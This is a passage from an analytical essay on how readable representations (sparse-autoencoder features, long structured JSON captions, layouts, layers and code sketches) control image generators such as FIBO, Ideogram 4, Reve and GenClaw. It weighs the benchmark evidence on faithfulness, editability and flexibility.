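Suppose a second model produces the same distribution of pictures, meets the first two assumptions, and gives no concept more parts than the true model does. Kong and colleagues prove that its concepts must then match the true ones, except that their order and the labels of their values may differ. The limit on parts excludes rotated versions, because mixing "wheel" and "door" into two new concepts could leave the pictures unchanged but would generally add connections.

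One study trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1-Schnell at three noise levels, then used a causal discovery algorithm to link features across levels. For a picture of a cat, a feature from the noisiest level covered the whole face, and one from the least noisy level covered the eyes. Switching off the strongest feature changed the picture by 0.220 in LPIPS at the noisiest level, 0.020 at the middle level and 0.002 at the least noisy.

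They also used the features to remove nudity. On prompts designed to get past safeguards, a detector found nudity in 98.7% of the original model's pictures and 0.66% after the intervention, compared with 1.99% for the best earlier method. FID on ordinary prompts rose only from 16.71 to 17.02. In three editing tasks, sparse autoencoders with the hierarchy kept pictures closer to the originals than sparse autoencoders without it, with CLIP similarities of 0.91 to 0.96 against 0.83 to 0.95.

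These experiments are good evidence that the features are useful, but they can't confirm that the features are the true concepts, because nobody has a list of true concepts for Stable Diffusion. The method also doesn't match the theorem, which limits how many connections each concept has. A sparse autoencoder instead limits how many features are active at once. Kong and colleagues treat this as an approximation of the theorem's limit, but a dictionary could have few active features and still need dense links between levels.

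### What the dictionary leaves out

The main objection to post-hoc interpretation is that it describes only part of the computation, and perhaps not the part that matters. An activation equals its reconstruction plus a remainder:

$$h = b + \sum_i s_i f_i + e$$

The remainder $e$ held between 26% and 41% of the variance in Surkov and colleagues' basic dictionaries, and between 22% and 64% in those of Tinaz and colleagues. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which studies language models, warns that a sparse autoencoder is not guaranteed to find every feature.

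The size of the remainder doesn't reliably indicate its importance. When Surkov and colleagues replaced a block's output with its reconstruction, the pictures changed most for the block whose dictionary explained the most variance. That block appears to control the overall composition, so small errors there may have large effects. A tiny remainder doesn't guarantee a readable dictionary either. One of Xu and colleagues' sparse autoencoders explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its features were in use, probably because a few directions accounted for nearly all the variation.

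*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) separates two standards for an explanation. The weaker standard requires the explanation to give the same outputs as the model, and the stronger one also requires its intermediate steps to match the model's. A successful edit meets neither standard by itself, because it shows only that adding a direction can change the picture. The model might normally produce the same result in another way. Tinaz and colleagues needed very strong edits to move objects, and they suspect that the U-Net's skip connections carry information around the edited layer.

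Switching a feature off is a better test of whether the model relies on it. Kong and colleagues' results on nudity are encouraging, while Surkov and colleagues' trouble deleting objects is less encouraging. In one example, they tried to remove a laptop from a lion's table. The prompt still mentioned the laptop, and they subtracted its features only where it stood, so the model could draw it elsewhere.

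Language models have also proved hard to explain completely. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from full explanations to safety work that can produce results within 18 months.

For many edits, though, understanding part of the representation is enough. Adding a feature to the original activation leaves the rest in place, including the information that nobody has decoded. To make a cube green, an editor needs one direction that reliably adds green inside the cube's outline, but doesn't need to know how the model represents the grain of the table. There is good evidence that this works for colour, material and style, and for position if the edit comes early enough.

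A partial account of a model's representations is less useful when an edit has to leave the surroundings exactly as they were, and least useful for predicting what a picture will contain. An active laptop feature is a good sign that the picture will include a laptop, but an inactive one is little evidence that it won't, because the model could represent the laptop in the part the account leaves out.

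## Structured captions: how much of a picture can be written down

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for readable structure in a network after training. A structured caption is readable from the start and sits outside the network. If the caption could describe a picture completely, people could read and edit it without ever looking at the latents.

The image company Bria built a generator around this idea. *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words* (Gutflaish, Kachlon and colleagues, 2025) describes FIBO, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 120 million licensed pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote a JSON caption for each picture. The captions average about 1,160 tokens, and the longest have 1,800.

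### What goes into a FIBO caption

The schema begins with a summary and a list of objects. Each object has fields for its location, relative size, shape and colour, texture, orientation and relationship to other objects. People also have fields for pose, expression, clothing and action. Other fields cover the background, lighting, composition, mood, camera, lettering and artistic style. Most values are ordinary words, such as "top-left" for a location or "medium" for a size. The captioner can list at most five objects and must describe any others as background.

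A captioner that writes free prose describes some details of an image and omits others. Gutflaish and colleagues argue that training on these incomplete descriptions teaches a generator to ignore parts of its prompt. Their schema requires the captioner to cover the same attributes for every image. Farid and colleagues' experiments with incomplete labels support that reasoning.

Few users would write such a caption by hand, so a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, writes it for them. Bria AI (2025) describes three modes. "Generate" expands a short request into a full caption, "Refine" changes an existing caption to follow an instruction such as "make the owl brown", and "Inspire" writes a caption for a picture the user supplies. Gemini can do all three, and so can a much smaller open model that Gutflaish and colleagues fine-tuned for the purpose.

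Long captions take a lot of compute to process, because attention compares every token with every other. FIBO reads its captions with SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and uses the outputs of many of its layers. An earlier method added each layer's vectors to the sequence as extra tokens. FIBO's method, DimFusion, keeps the number of tokens the same. Half of each token's vector holds the running text encoding, and the other half holds the output of the matching SmolLM3 layer, which the network replaces at the next block. In a test with small models, DimFusion cut the time per training step from 0.8 to 0.5 seconds, with a slightly better FID (15.58 against 15.90).

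### Long captions against short ones

To test the effect of the captions, Gutflaish and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same pictures for 100,000 steps. The model trained with long structured captions reached an FID of 19.01, and the model trained with short captions reached 34.04. So the readable format made this generator learn faster, the opposite of what a trade-off would lead us to expect.

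But length and structure changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The scores may also overstate the benefit of long captions. If each model received its own kind of caption at test time, the long ones gave the generator more information about the photographs that FID used for comparison. The captions also help only if the text encoder can use them. In the DimFusion test, a model with T5 as its encoder also trained on long structured captions for 150,000 steps and reached only 36.46.

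Chen and colleagues come closer to separating length from content. They wrote captions of the same facts in prose of three lengths and in JSON with increasing numbers of fields, then trained a separate generator on each version. Longer prose barely changed the training loss, while additional JSON fields lowered it and also led to better pictures. In the table below, GenEval2 is a newer version of GenEval, and the last column shows an AI judge's net preference for each version over the shortest one.

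| Fields added at this level | Tokens | GenEval2 | Net preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base fields | 447 | 46.8 | |
| Bounding boxes | 542 | 48.7 | 8.0 |
| Scene context | 647 | 49.7 | 17.3 |
| Changeable attributes | 803 | 52.9 | 22.7 |
| Depth and relations | 1,062 | 55.2 | 24.7 |
| Photography of each element | 1,374 | 57.7 | 26.0 |

Longer captions therefore help only when they add facts. It remains unclear whether JSON is better than prose containing the same facts, because the prose versions lacked the extra facts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison tests content and organization together.

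*i1* (2026) describes a generator that was trained only on long captions and did poorly on the short prompts of GenEval. Rewriting the prompts with a language model restored strong performance, but repeating each short prompt many times also worked, even though repetition adds no information. The generator had apparently come to depend on the length of its input as well as the content.

FIBO avoids this problem by expanding every prompt first. On GenEval it scored 0.85, against 0.87 for Qwen-Image, which has 20 billion parameters. FIBO was slightly better at positioning objects (0.80 against 0.77) and clearly worse at counting them (0.79 against 0.91). There is less evidence on unusual combinations. Gutflaish and colleagues show FIBO drawing a bear doing a handstand and a woman writing with a dart, where rival models drew more typical scenes. On the "imagination" prompts of a larger benchmark,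 an AI judge gave FIBO 90.5 for matching the prompt and Qwen-Image 79.4. That result is partly due to Gemini, which wrote out the scenes in detail before FIBO drew them.

### Why one edit mostly changes one thing

To edit a picture, FIBO generates it again from a changed caption and the same random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. With a deterministic sampler, the result depends only on the noise $\epsilon$ and the caption $c$:

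$$x = F(\epsilon, c)$$

The noise stays the same, so any change in the picture must come from the caption, but editing one word can still change the rest of the scene. Suppose the prompt is "a red cube beside a blue ball", and that red cubes in the training data are mostly toys on carpets while green ones mostly lie on lawns. The prompt doesn't specify the floor, so the generator picks one that suits the other words. Changing "red" to "green" may turn the carpet into grass. A long caption already describes the carpet in its background field. The edit doesn't change that field, and the generator has much less to fill in.

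FIBO was never trained on before-and-after pairs, so this ability is a by-product of the captions. Gutflaish and colleagues say that changing one attribute "typically" affects only the matching part of the picture. They support this with example pictures but do not measure how much else changed.

Some side effects are likely. Details that no field mentions, such as the grain of the table, still depend on the generator. SmolLM3 also computes each word's vector from the words before it, so a new colour early in the caption slightly alters the vectors of all the later words. And one property may appear in several fields. The cube's redness could appear in the summary, the object's description, its colour field, the ball's relationship field ("to the right of the red cube") and the colour scheme for the whole picture. An edit has to change all of them, which is a good reason to use the Refine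 mode.

### From photograph to caption and back

Gutflaish and colleagues designed a test called Text-as-a-Bottleneck Reconstruction (TaBR) to measure how much a caption can convey. A model captions a real photograph, and two generators each try to recreate the photograph from the caption alone. People then look at the original and both reconstructions and pick the closer one. The test has people compare pictures because they can do that easily, whereas they struggle to check a picture against a thousand words.

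The test used 60 photographs that FIBO had not trained on. In a separate study with 150 captions, people chose the picture they liked better. The table gives both results as percentages, and ties make up the rest.

| Compared with | FIBO closer to the original | Other model closer | Preferred FIBO | Preferred the other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 90.5 | 2.9 | 69.1 | 19.0 |
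| HiDream-I1 | 88.9 | 4.5 | 42.3 | 43.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 76.9 | 8.0 | 58.6 | 30.4 |
| FLUX.1-Krea-dev | 66.4 | 13.9 | 47.5 | 35.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 59.2 | 22.0 | 42.1 | 40.2 |

HiDream's pictures were as popular as FIBO's, but they almost never came closer to the photograph than FIBO's did. Evidently a picture can be attractive without being faithful, and training on long captions improved faithfulness much more than attractiveness.

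TaBR ranks generators but doesn't measure how closely any of them reproduces the original picture. FIBO could win every comparison even if its pictures had the right pose and camera angle but the wrong person. The ranking may also partly reflect the caption format. FLUX.1-dev's text encoder cuts off everything after 512 tokens, as Chen and colleagues note, so more than half of an average FIBO caption would be lost.

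A reconstruction can also fail because of the captioner. *Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) gives the example of a small black dog in a yellow beanie and glasses, which some captioning models took for a monkey, so no generator could recover the dog from their captions. The paper addresses this by rewarding the captioner when the reconstruction resembles the original. With this reward, the captions grew longer and richer, although nobody had asked for more detail. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's models, describes a simpler precaution in which the captioner scans each quarter of the picture and then the centre to overlook less.

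### Twenty thousand bits

A rough calculation puts a ceiling on what a FIBO caption could hold. Each token is one choice from SmolLM3's vocabulary of about 128,000, and such a choice carries at most 17 bits. FIBO's latents come from the autoencoder of the Wan 2.2 video models, which shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 16 and keeps 48 numbers per cell. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells, or 196,608 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the two totals are

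$$1{,}160 \times 17 = 19{,}720 \text{ bits} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 64 \times 64 \times 48 \times 16 = 3{,}145{,}728 \text{ bits}$$

The latents take up about 160 times as much space as the caption, which has a tenth of a bit for each latent number.

That ratio greatly overstates what a viewer would miss. The decoder doesn't need 16 bits of precision, and if 4 bits per number gave a picture that looked the same, the ratio would fall to 40. Neighbouring cells also resemble each other, so many of the numbers are partly predictable. A large share of the remaining bits record detail like Dieleman's blades of grass, which a generator can make up from the word "grass".

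The caption's total is inflated too. Field names such as "lighting" recur in every caption and carry no information, and a good language model can predict many of the other words. If the average token carried 3 bits, the caption would hold about 3,500 bits, some of which would only reflect the choice of wording, such as "sofa" instead of "couch".

Chen and colleagues have a measure that leaves most of this out. For a caption $y$ and a picture $I$, they ask a vision-language model how likely each word is with and without the picture, and add up the differences:

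$$\text{GPG}(y, I) = \sum_t m_t\big[\log p(y_t \mid I, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big]$$

The mask $m_t$ restricts the sum to words with content. If "red" has a probability of 0.1 without the picture and 0.9 with it, it contributes $\ln 9$, or 2.2 nats. A word that was already certain without the picture contributes nothing. Across 15 caption formats, the generator's training loss fell almost linearly as this sum rose, with a correlation of −0.98. Chen and colleagues fitted a line to nine of the formats, and it closely predicted the loss for the other six. They trained each generator only once, on one architecture, but within those limits the information in a caption predicts its usefulness better than its length does.

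A bit count is also a poor guide to whether a picture can be put into words. About 50 bits would be enough to give every photograph ever taken its own number, so 20,000 bits are plenty for telling pictures apart. But a generator could use such a number only if it had stored the photographs. A caption has to rely on the meanings of its words. Words can describe "a tufted grey sofa" efficiently, but they are poor at conveying the exact outline of a cat, the face of a particular stranger, the rhythm of someone's brushwork, or a shade between olive and moss. Such details are most of what is lost between a photograph and its reconstruction.

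When FIBO generates a new picture, the information missing from the caption does no harm, because the diffusion network still works on all 196,608 latent numbers and the starting noise determines whatever the caption leaves open. The side channel served the same purpose in the concept bottlenecks. Premise 3, about losing information, therefore applies fully when a caption has to replace an existing photograph, but hardly at all when it describes a picture that has yet to be generated.

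### Boxes and colour codes in Ideogram 4

Numbers can supply some of the detail that words leave out. Naming one of nine regions, such as "top-left", conveys about 3 bits, while a box with four coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000 conveys nearly 40. A colour word chosen from 32 conveys 5 bits, and a six-digit colour code conveys 24. *BBQ-to-Image*, a follow-up to FIBO, adds numeric boxes and colour values to the captions without changing the architecture, and reports strong alignment with the boxes and more accurate colours. Farid and colleagues also found that exact values worked better in their much smaller models.

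Ideogram (2026) built both kinds of number into Ideogram 4.0, an open-weight generator for graphic design that it released in June 2026. According to the official model card, which Unsloth's *Ideogram 4* (2026) reproduces, the model has 9.3 billion parameters and was trained only on JSON captions. The company says this gives training and use the same format, and that exhaustive captions let the model learn more from each picture.

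According to AMD, which supplies processors for the service, the company reports 0.97 on a test of whether English lettering is readable and correctly spelled. For layout, Morphic cites a score of 0.69 on 7Bench. The score is the area where the requested box and the drawn object overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over many objects. A box of the right size would score 0.69 if it were shifted sideways by 18% of its width. For the cube in the running example, that shift is about 5% of the picture's width, which is accurate enough for a poster but not for a technical drawing.

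Ideogram's guide to the format, reprinted in Releasebot's *Ideogram Release Notes* (2026), recommends at most five elements per picture, the same number as FIBO's cap on objects, although one of Ideogram's showcase posters has twelve. Lettering works best in strings of no more than five to seven words. The style fields must come in a fixed order, which differs between photographs and illustrations, because the model was trained on them in that order. This makes a caption harder to write correctly than to read, since a person would understand the fields in any order.

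The guide also warns that words such as "moody" and "vibrant" have less effect than they did in earlier versions, and suggests naming a light source and its direction instead. Users can still get a mood by describing what produces it, but if they don't know what does, they now depend on a language model to turn the mood into a description.

### Where the makers of these models stop using words

Even with all these fields, Ideogram found that the same description of a style gives different results from one picture to the next. Its solution is the style code, a short string such as SC_7f3d2 that the software extracts from a finished picture. Users can attach the code to later requests, alongside the readable caption, to preserve the original's look, but nobody can tell from the string what that look is.

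Krea, a company whose generator is meant for exploring styles, uses pictures for the same purpose. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026) describes a system that copies the style or mood of one or more reference pictures but as little of their content as possible. Users can set how strongly a style is applied and mix several styles in chosen proportions. The report presents this as a way to express an intention "when words are insufficient". Krea 2 also has a language model that expands short prompts, so the references supplement text.

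Krea's filtering of its training data bears more directly on flexibility. The company removed pictures if vision-language models consistently missed something important in them. This makes sense, since a wrong caption teaches the generator a wrong connection between words and images. But if captioners do badly on a certain kind of abstract texture, for example, the generator trains on fewer examples of it and may be worse at drawing it for everyone, including users who would have supplied a reference picture. In the literature on captions, this is the closest thing to the loss of flexibility that the argument for a trade-off predicts. It results from the weaknesses of current captioners, though, so it should shrink as they improve.

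Editing has also moved away from captions. A caption can't restore the exact pixels of a photograph, so a user who wants to keep a particular face needs a model that starts from the picture itself. Ideogram 4.5, released by October 2026, is such a model. Ideogram says the model reduces the small shifts in colour and texture that build up over repeated edits, and that users can fit an edited crop back into the original without a visible seam. (Runware's *Ideogram 4.0* also lists a version 4.6.) In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, OpenAI describes the same aim of changing one element and preserving the rest. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) reports that the editor also lets people place lettering and sketch an object where they want it.

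### Reading a thousand words

FIBO's captions are too long for anyone to read one for every picture. Gutflaish and colleagues give this as the reason people can't be asked to judge pictures against the captions, and it is why TaBR exists. *InCoDe*, a paper on controlling image generation, argues that a representation should be succinct as well as informative and interpretable, but FIBO's design gives up succinctness.

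The longest captions may be longer than necessary. In Chen and colleagues' table, the 803-token version already had 22.7 of the 26 points of preference. The last 571 tokens added little to the judge's preference, though they did help with matching the prompt. *Draw and Tell* (2026), which trains image generators to write such descriptions themselves, uses far shorter ones, which cover the number, colour and position of every object and the relations between them in about 116 tokens on average.

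Most editing doesn't require reading the whole caption. A photographer who dislikes the shadows can go to the lighting field and ignore the rest. For this purpose, a long schema with clear labels is more readable than a short paragraph. The labels need some care, however, because FIBO's captions label a person's arms left or right from that person's point of view, so the "left arm" of someone facing the camera is on the right of the picture.

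Checking the caption as a whole is harder, and it matters because the language model can add or change details. Ideogram's expander, Magic Prompt, adds objects to sparse scenes, turns "cream or ivory" into "cream", and may replace "retro sneaker" with a specific Nike shoe. Users can see these choices if they read the caption, which is an improvement on a generator that makes them invisibly. The quality of the choices also depends heavily on the language model. With the generator held fixed, Chen and colleagues raised the score on one test of prompt following from 46.4% to 86.8% by replacing a language model of 0.8 billion parameters with one of 397 billion.

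Even captions that a company has chosen to showcase can contain mistakes. Ideogram illustrates its training method with a photograph of a living room and its caption. In the caption, the wall is orange in the summary but mustard yellow in the background field. It is also mustard yellow in the recreated picture.

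## Layouts, layers and code that people and agents can edit

A long caption can put a cube on the left of a picture, but to move it slightly further left, a user has to reword the caption, and the result may not be what they intended. A layout, a stack of layers or a short drawing program stores the same information as objects and coordinates. People can drag the objects with a mouse, and software agents can rewrite them. The generator that turns these formats into pixels still works on latents that nobody can read, so their value depends on how much of the picture they control.

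### Swapping the cube and the ball

Reve 2.0, released in June 2026, generates images in two stages. A language model writes a layout from any mixture of instructions, pictures and existing layouts, and a renderer turns the layout into pixels. Reve made the language model by further training open-weight Qwen models on billions of images, starting from detailed annotations by people. Each region of a layout has a location, size and description. It can also have a colour or a reference picture, and it can contain smaller regions.

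Reve also offers the steps separately to programmers. One service writes a layout from a prompt without drawing anything, another derives a layout from an existing picture, and a third renders a layout. A person or an agent can therefore step in between planning and drawing. For the running example, the language model might produce this layout, with invented field names and values:

```
{
  "scene": "plain table, soft light from above",
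  "regions": [
    {"id": 1, "description": "red cube, matt paint",
     "box": [0.15, 0.45, 0.40, 0.70]},
    {"id": 2, "description": "glossy blue ball",
     "box": [0.60, 0.45, 0.85, 0.70],
     "regions": [
       {"id": 3, "description": "faint red reflection of the cube",
        "box": [0.61, 0.52, 0.66, 0.63]}
     ]}
  ]
}
```

Suppose a user wants to swap the two objects. The cube and the ball exchange coordinates. If the software moves the reflection along with the ball, its box becomes [0.16, 0.52, 0.21, 0.63]. That is on the ball's left side, but the cube is now on the right, so a careful agent would mirror the box to [0.34, 0.52, 0.39, 0.63]. The shadows have no regions, so the renderer has to infer where they fall. It also has to fill in the parts of the table that the cube's corners used to hide.

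The renderer can work from the new layout alone, or it can also take the old picture as a reference. A reference preserves details, but it also carries over the small artefacts that every generated picture contains, and each further edit adds more. According to Reve's *Images you can touch*, which describes version 2.1, the new renderer slows this decay, and rendering from the layout alone avoids it because no old pixels are reused. But the new cube may then look different from the old one, because many cubes fit the description "red cube, matt paint".

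### What fifty regions add

To find out how much of a picture a layout can convey, Reve described existing pictures with different numbers of regions, rendered them again without using any of the original pixels, and measured the CLIP similarity between original and reconstruction:

| Regions | CLIP similarity | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.865 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 63% |
| 20 | 0.913 | 75% |
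| 30 | 0.923 | 91% |
| 40 | 0.927 | 97% |
| 50 | 0.929 | 100% |

The first ten regions account for 0.040 of the total gain of 0.064, or just over 60%, while the last ten add 0.002. Most of the gain on this measure therefore comes from a layout short enough for a person to check.

CLIP similarity is a poor measure of the rest. It compares pictures by their general content, which is why the score is already 0.865 with no regions. A reconstruction with a different person in the same kind of kitchen could score high. CLIP is also probably worse at position than at colour, so a reconstruction that swapped the cube and the ball might score almost as high. Position is the main thing a box adds to a caption, so the score may also miss some of what layouts do well. Human comparisons like those in Bria's reconstruction test would be more informative, as would pixel error.

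Reve also reports a large experiment in which layout models consistently made better pictures than prompt-based generators of equal size. This comparison matters most for the trade-off question, because a loss of capability should appear there. But Reve's post gives no figures, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The post also doesn't establish whether the format or the amount of description made the difference. Reve reports that pictures also improve when the language model writes more regions before rendering, but the cause is uncertain here too, since more regions also mean more facts about the picture.

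### Second place in June

Public rankings give some idea of how good the pictures are. On Arena (2026), people vote between two pictures made from the same prompt, and the site converts the votes into a rating. On June 5, OpenAI led with 1385 points, followed by Reve with 1273 and Google with 1269. On the usual scale for such ratings, voters would prefer OpenAI's picture to Reve's about 66% of the time. Reve's lead over Google is smaller than the margin of error.

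Version 2.1 followed on July 9, according to Runware's *Reve 2.1*. Reve announced that it had regained second place overall with less than a tenth of the compute of the laboratories ranked just above and below it. But by August 10, Microsoft's model was second, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). A separate ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, includes models up to September 2026 and ranks OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 first. The only Reve model on it dates from March 2025.

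A generator that draws from readable layouts can thus compete with the best, at least for a time. We can't tell from the rankings whether the layouts helped, because the companies also differ in data and compute, among other things. The ratings also don't measure how well anyone can edit a layout, because voters judge pictures made from prompts.

### Layers of pixels

A layout describes an object, while a layer contains its pixels. Each pixel in a layer has a colour $F$ and an opacity $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. To show a layer in front of a background of colour $B$, the software computes

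$$C = \alpha F + (1-\alpha)B$$

If a strand of hair covers 30% of a pixel, $\alpha$ is 0.3, and the pixel shows 30% hair colour and 70% background colour. An ordinary picture stores only the mixture $C$, so moving the head also moves some of the old background. With layers, the software recalculates the mixture at the new position.

Moving the cube's layer changes no pixels in the ball's layer, which editing a caption or layout can't guarantee. But the cube's red reflection is part of the ball's layer, so it stays there after the cube has gone. Splitting an existing picture into layers also leaves holes where one object hid another, and a generator has to fill them.

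Qwen-Image-Layered (2025) is designed to split pictures into layers. In *GenClaw*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) judge that it suits simple separation but gives limited control over detailed edits. They built their own system from existing parts. A vision-language model assigns objects to layers, a segmentation program cuts them out, and an image model completes the hidden areas. A text file lists the layers with their order and transparency, and an agent can rewrite it.

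They tested editing on the ImgEdit benchmark. A vision-language model scored how well each system carried out the instruction, and PSNR measured how closely the rest of the picture matched the original. Higher is better for both.

| System | Instruction | PSNR outside the edit |
|---|---|---|
| GenClaw | 4.29 | 27.87 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 4.33 | 22.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 4.51 | 20.19 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 4.69 | 16.36 |

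GenClaw uses Gemini 3.1 Flash's image model as its default generator, so comparing the two is the most useful. Layers cut the squared error outside the edit to about a sixth, while the instruction score fell a little. The error would have been zero if untouched layers had gone into the final picture unchanged, so the system still changes some of the picture outside the edit, perhaps when it separates the picture into layers or when the generator blends the edit into its surroundings.

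### Sketches written as code

For new pictures, GenClaw has an agent write a program that draws a rough sketch. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6, first searches for any facts it needs, then chooses a kind of code that suits the picture. It uses SVG, a format for shapes and coordinates, for scenes with many objects and HTML for posters and menus. A browser or similar program runs the code to draw the sketch, and the image generator paints over it.

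The advantage is greatest for things that code can determine exactly. To draw seven cups, the agent writes code for seven cup shapes. For a ball in front of a mirror, it can build a small scene in Three.js, a 3D graphics library, and calculate where the reflection belongs. A list of boxes could include the reflection's position, but someone would have to work it out first.

Ye and colleagues report that GenClaw scored 0.878 overall on GenEval++, a test with prompts that combine numbers, colours, positions and sizes, while Gemini 3.1 Flash alone scored 0.775. On counting, GenClaw scored 0.95 and Gemini 0.85. Mind-Brush, an earlier agent that searches and reasons but passes its plan on in words, scored 0.782 overall. This suggests that the sketch matters and not just the extra reasoning. However, the two agents also differ in other ways, so a version of GenClaw without the sketch would have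 been a more direct test.

GenClaw had little advantage in lettering. On a test of long texts, it scored 0.989 in English and 0.988 in Chinese, while Seedream 4.5, an ordinary image generator, scored 0.989 and 0.987. Generators seem to be catching up here, and the researchers expect the agent's benefit to shrink as image models improve.

The sketch can't be the finished picture because, as Ye and colleagues point out, pure code has trouble with complex lighting, feathered edges, hair and natural textures. This is a limit on readable code more than on code in general. A program could reproduce any hair exactly by listing the colour of every pixel, but nobody could read it.

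The remedy is to leave those details to the generator, which works only if the generator is strong. Current open-source generators often produced severe artefacts or kept the sketch's flat look. The generator has to ignore the sketch's hard outlines and plain colours, which aren't meant as instructions, while keeping its positions and numbers. A list of boxes avoids this problem because it has no visual style. The agent also makes mistakes, such as giving wrong coordinates or placing an object in front that should be behind, and the process is slow for simple requests.

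### Posters, canvases and a planning stage

*CreatiPoster* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a graphic design system, leaves much less to the diffusion model. A multimodal model writes a JSON program that specifies all the text and user-supplied pictures, including their fonts, positions, rotations and layer order. An ordinary drawing engine then renders these layers exactly as specified. The diffusion model takes the result as input and generates only the background behind it, so it can't misspell a headline or distort a logo.

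Ten volunteers rated posters made without user pictures, and those from Hong and colleagues' system averaged 2.80 out of 5, compared with 2.33 for Canva's Magic Design and 1.77 for Microsoft Designer. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 score the arrangement of elements, no system reached 3, so an editable plan can still produce a mediocre design. The approach also suits posters far better than photographs, because almost nothing in a photograph is text or a logo on top of a background.

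Two commercial products are closer to Reve's. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image* lets users arrange a picture with boxes on a canvas and edit a finished one box by box. The company promises that everything the user didn't touch stays exactly where it was, but supports this with examples instead of measurements. Canva's first image model, Craft, plans the relationships between elements and the placement of text before rendering. The company trained it on millions of templates made by people, according to EconoTimes' *Canva Launches Craft Image Model That Plans Layouts Before Rendering* (2026). Users can convert a finished picture into editable elements with a separate tool, which is different from editing the plan. A planning stage could help the generator even if nobody saw the plan.

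| System | What people or agents can edit | What the generator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reve 2.1 | place, size, colour and description of each region | details the description omits |
| GenClaw, layers | pixels, order and transparency of each object | whatever an object used to hide |
| GenClaw, sketch | number, position, lettering and geometry | texture, material and lighting |
| CreatiPoster | all text and supplied pictures | the background |
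| FLUX 3 Image | boxes on a canvas | the detailed content of each box |
| Canva Craft | elements recovered from the finished picture | the plan and the pixels |

### Thirty versions of a beach

When a prompt is as short as "a beach", whoever writes the layout has to decide nearly everything in it. *SLayR* (Braunstein, Petekkaya and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models do this. LayoutGPT, an existing system, failed about two thirds of the time, producing a single box labelled with the prompt. With better instructions and examples, GPT-4o wrote sensible layouts, but they resembled one another.

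Braunstein and colleagues generated 30 layouts for each of 20 kinds of scene. They measured variety as the average distance between each box and the most similar box for the same object in the other layouts. This was 93 for GPT-4o and 187 for their own model. A third model reached 231, but partly by putting things in absurd places, such as a floor at the top of the picture. Sixty people also rated sets of finished pictures, and the researchers found that their model offered the best balance of variety and plausibility. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may do better.

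This is a loss of flexibility in the sense used here, since the system produces a narrower range of pictures. But the readable format didn't cause it. The same format gave varied pictures when a different model filled it in, and pictures made with no layout at all also varied little in content. SLayR writes its layouts by flow matching, so it starts from random noise as an image generator does. For each object $j$ it produces a list of numbers

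$$x^j = (b^j,\ c^j,\ \alpha^j)$$

where $b^j$ is the box, $c^j$ a compressed CLIP vector for the kind of object, and $\alpha^j$ a number that decides whether the object exists. The program discards objects with $\alpha^j$ below 0.5. Different noise gives a different beach.

The remedy makes the plan slightly less readable, because SLayR passes the CLIP vectors straight to the image generator and translates them into words only for display. The label "parasol", for example, is the closest match in a list of words, and the vector the generator receives may mean something a little different.

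People can supply the variety too. De Simone, Boggust and colleagues (2026) argue in *Creo* that ordinary generators set composition, lighting and style before users have decided what they want. Their system starts with a rough sketch and adds detail in stages. At each stage the user can make changes by hand or with AI assistance, then lock decisions so that later edits don't undo them. The system applies each edit to the existing picture instead of regenerating the whole image.

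In a study that compared Creo with a one-step generator, participants felt more ownership of the pictures they made with Creo and could trace their own decisions in them. The pictures also varied more, as measured by their embeddings. Part of the feeling of ownership may come from having done more work. The greater variety is harder to dismiss, and it makes sense if people differ from one another more than a language model's answers do. De Simone and colleagues also value sketches because they look unfinished, since polished details can make a user settle on an idea too early. A layout with 50 regions might have the same disadvantage if the user sees it at the start.

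### Losing the scuff on the cube

A box in a layout records where an object is but leaves out most of its appearance. This hardly matters for a single picture, but it matters in a series of edits. Suppose a picture shows a ball and a cube with a scuff along one edge. The user moves the ball in front of the cube in one edit and moves it away in the next. The cube's box is correct throughout, but an editor that works from the latest picture no longer has the scuff, because the ball was covering it. The cube comes back with a clean edge or a different scuff.

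*LayoutRecall* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for layouts of three-dimensional boxes, in which users can also move the camera. The system stores latents from earlier pictures on the faces of each object's box. When the object comes back into view, the system follows lines of sight from the new camera position to the box and collects the latents there. An image editor based on FLUX.2 receives these latents and their positions in the new picture, and is trained with an extra objective that favors using the matching ones. The stored appearance moves with the box, so it should still fit after the user has turned the object or the camera. Chi and colleagues built a benchmark to test this, in which edits deliberately return to things that had gone out of view.

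The user can read and move the box, but nobody can read the latents on its faces. These latents serve the same purpose as the side channel in a concept bottleneck, but they belong to a particular object, so the user knows which object they describe and can move them with it. Reve's reference pictures also attach appearance to a region, and a person can at least look at them.

### Checking the picture against the plan

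All these systems combine a readable plan with a generator that nobody can read. As with FIBO's captions, the plan and the random noise together determine the picture, so changing one while keeping the other fixed shows how much the plan controls. If the plan stays the same and the noise changes, any differences between the resulting pictures come from the generator. If the noise stays the same and one part of the plan changes, ideally only the matching part of the picture changes.

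The available evidence suggests that control is partial. GenClaw scores 0.95 on counting, so the finished picture usually, but not always, has the right number of objects. Ideogram 4's drawn objects overlap well with their boxes but don't match them exactly. Braunstein and colleagues edited layouts while keeping the same noise, and found that changes spread beyond the altered objects. Reve states that users can change one region without affecting the rest, which would pass the second test, but it publishes no measurement of this.

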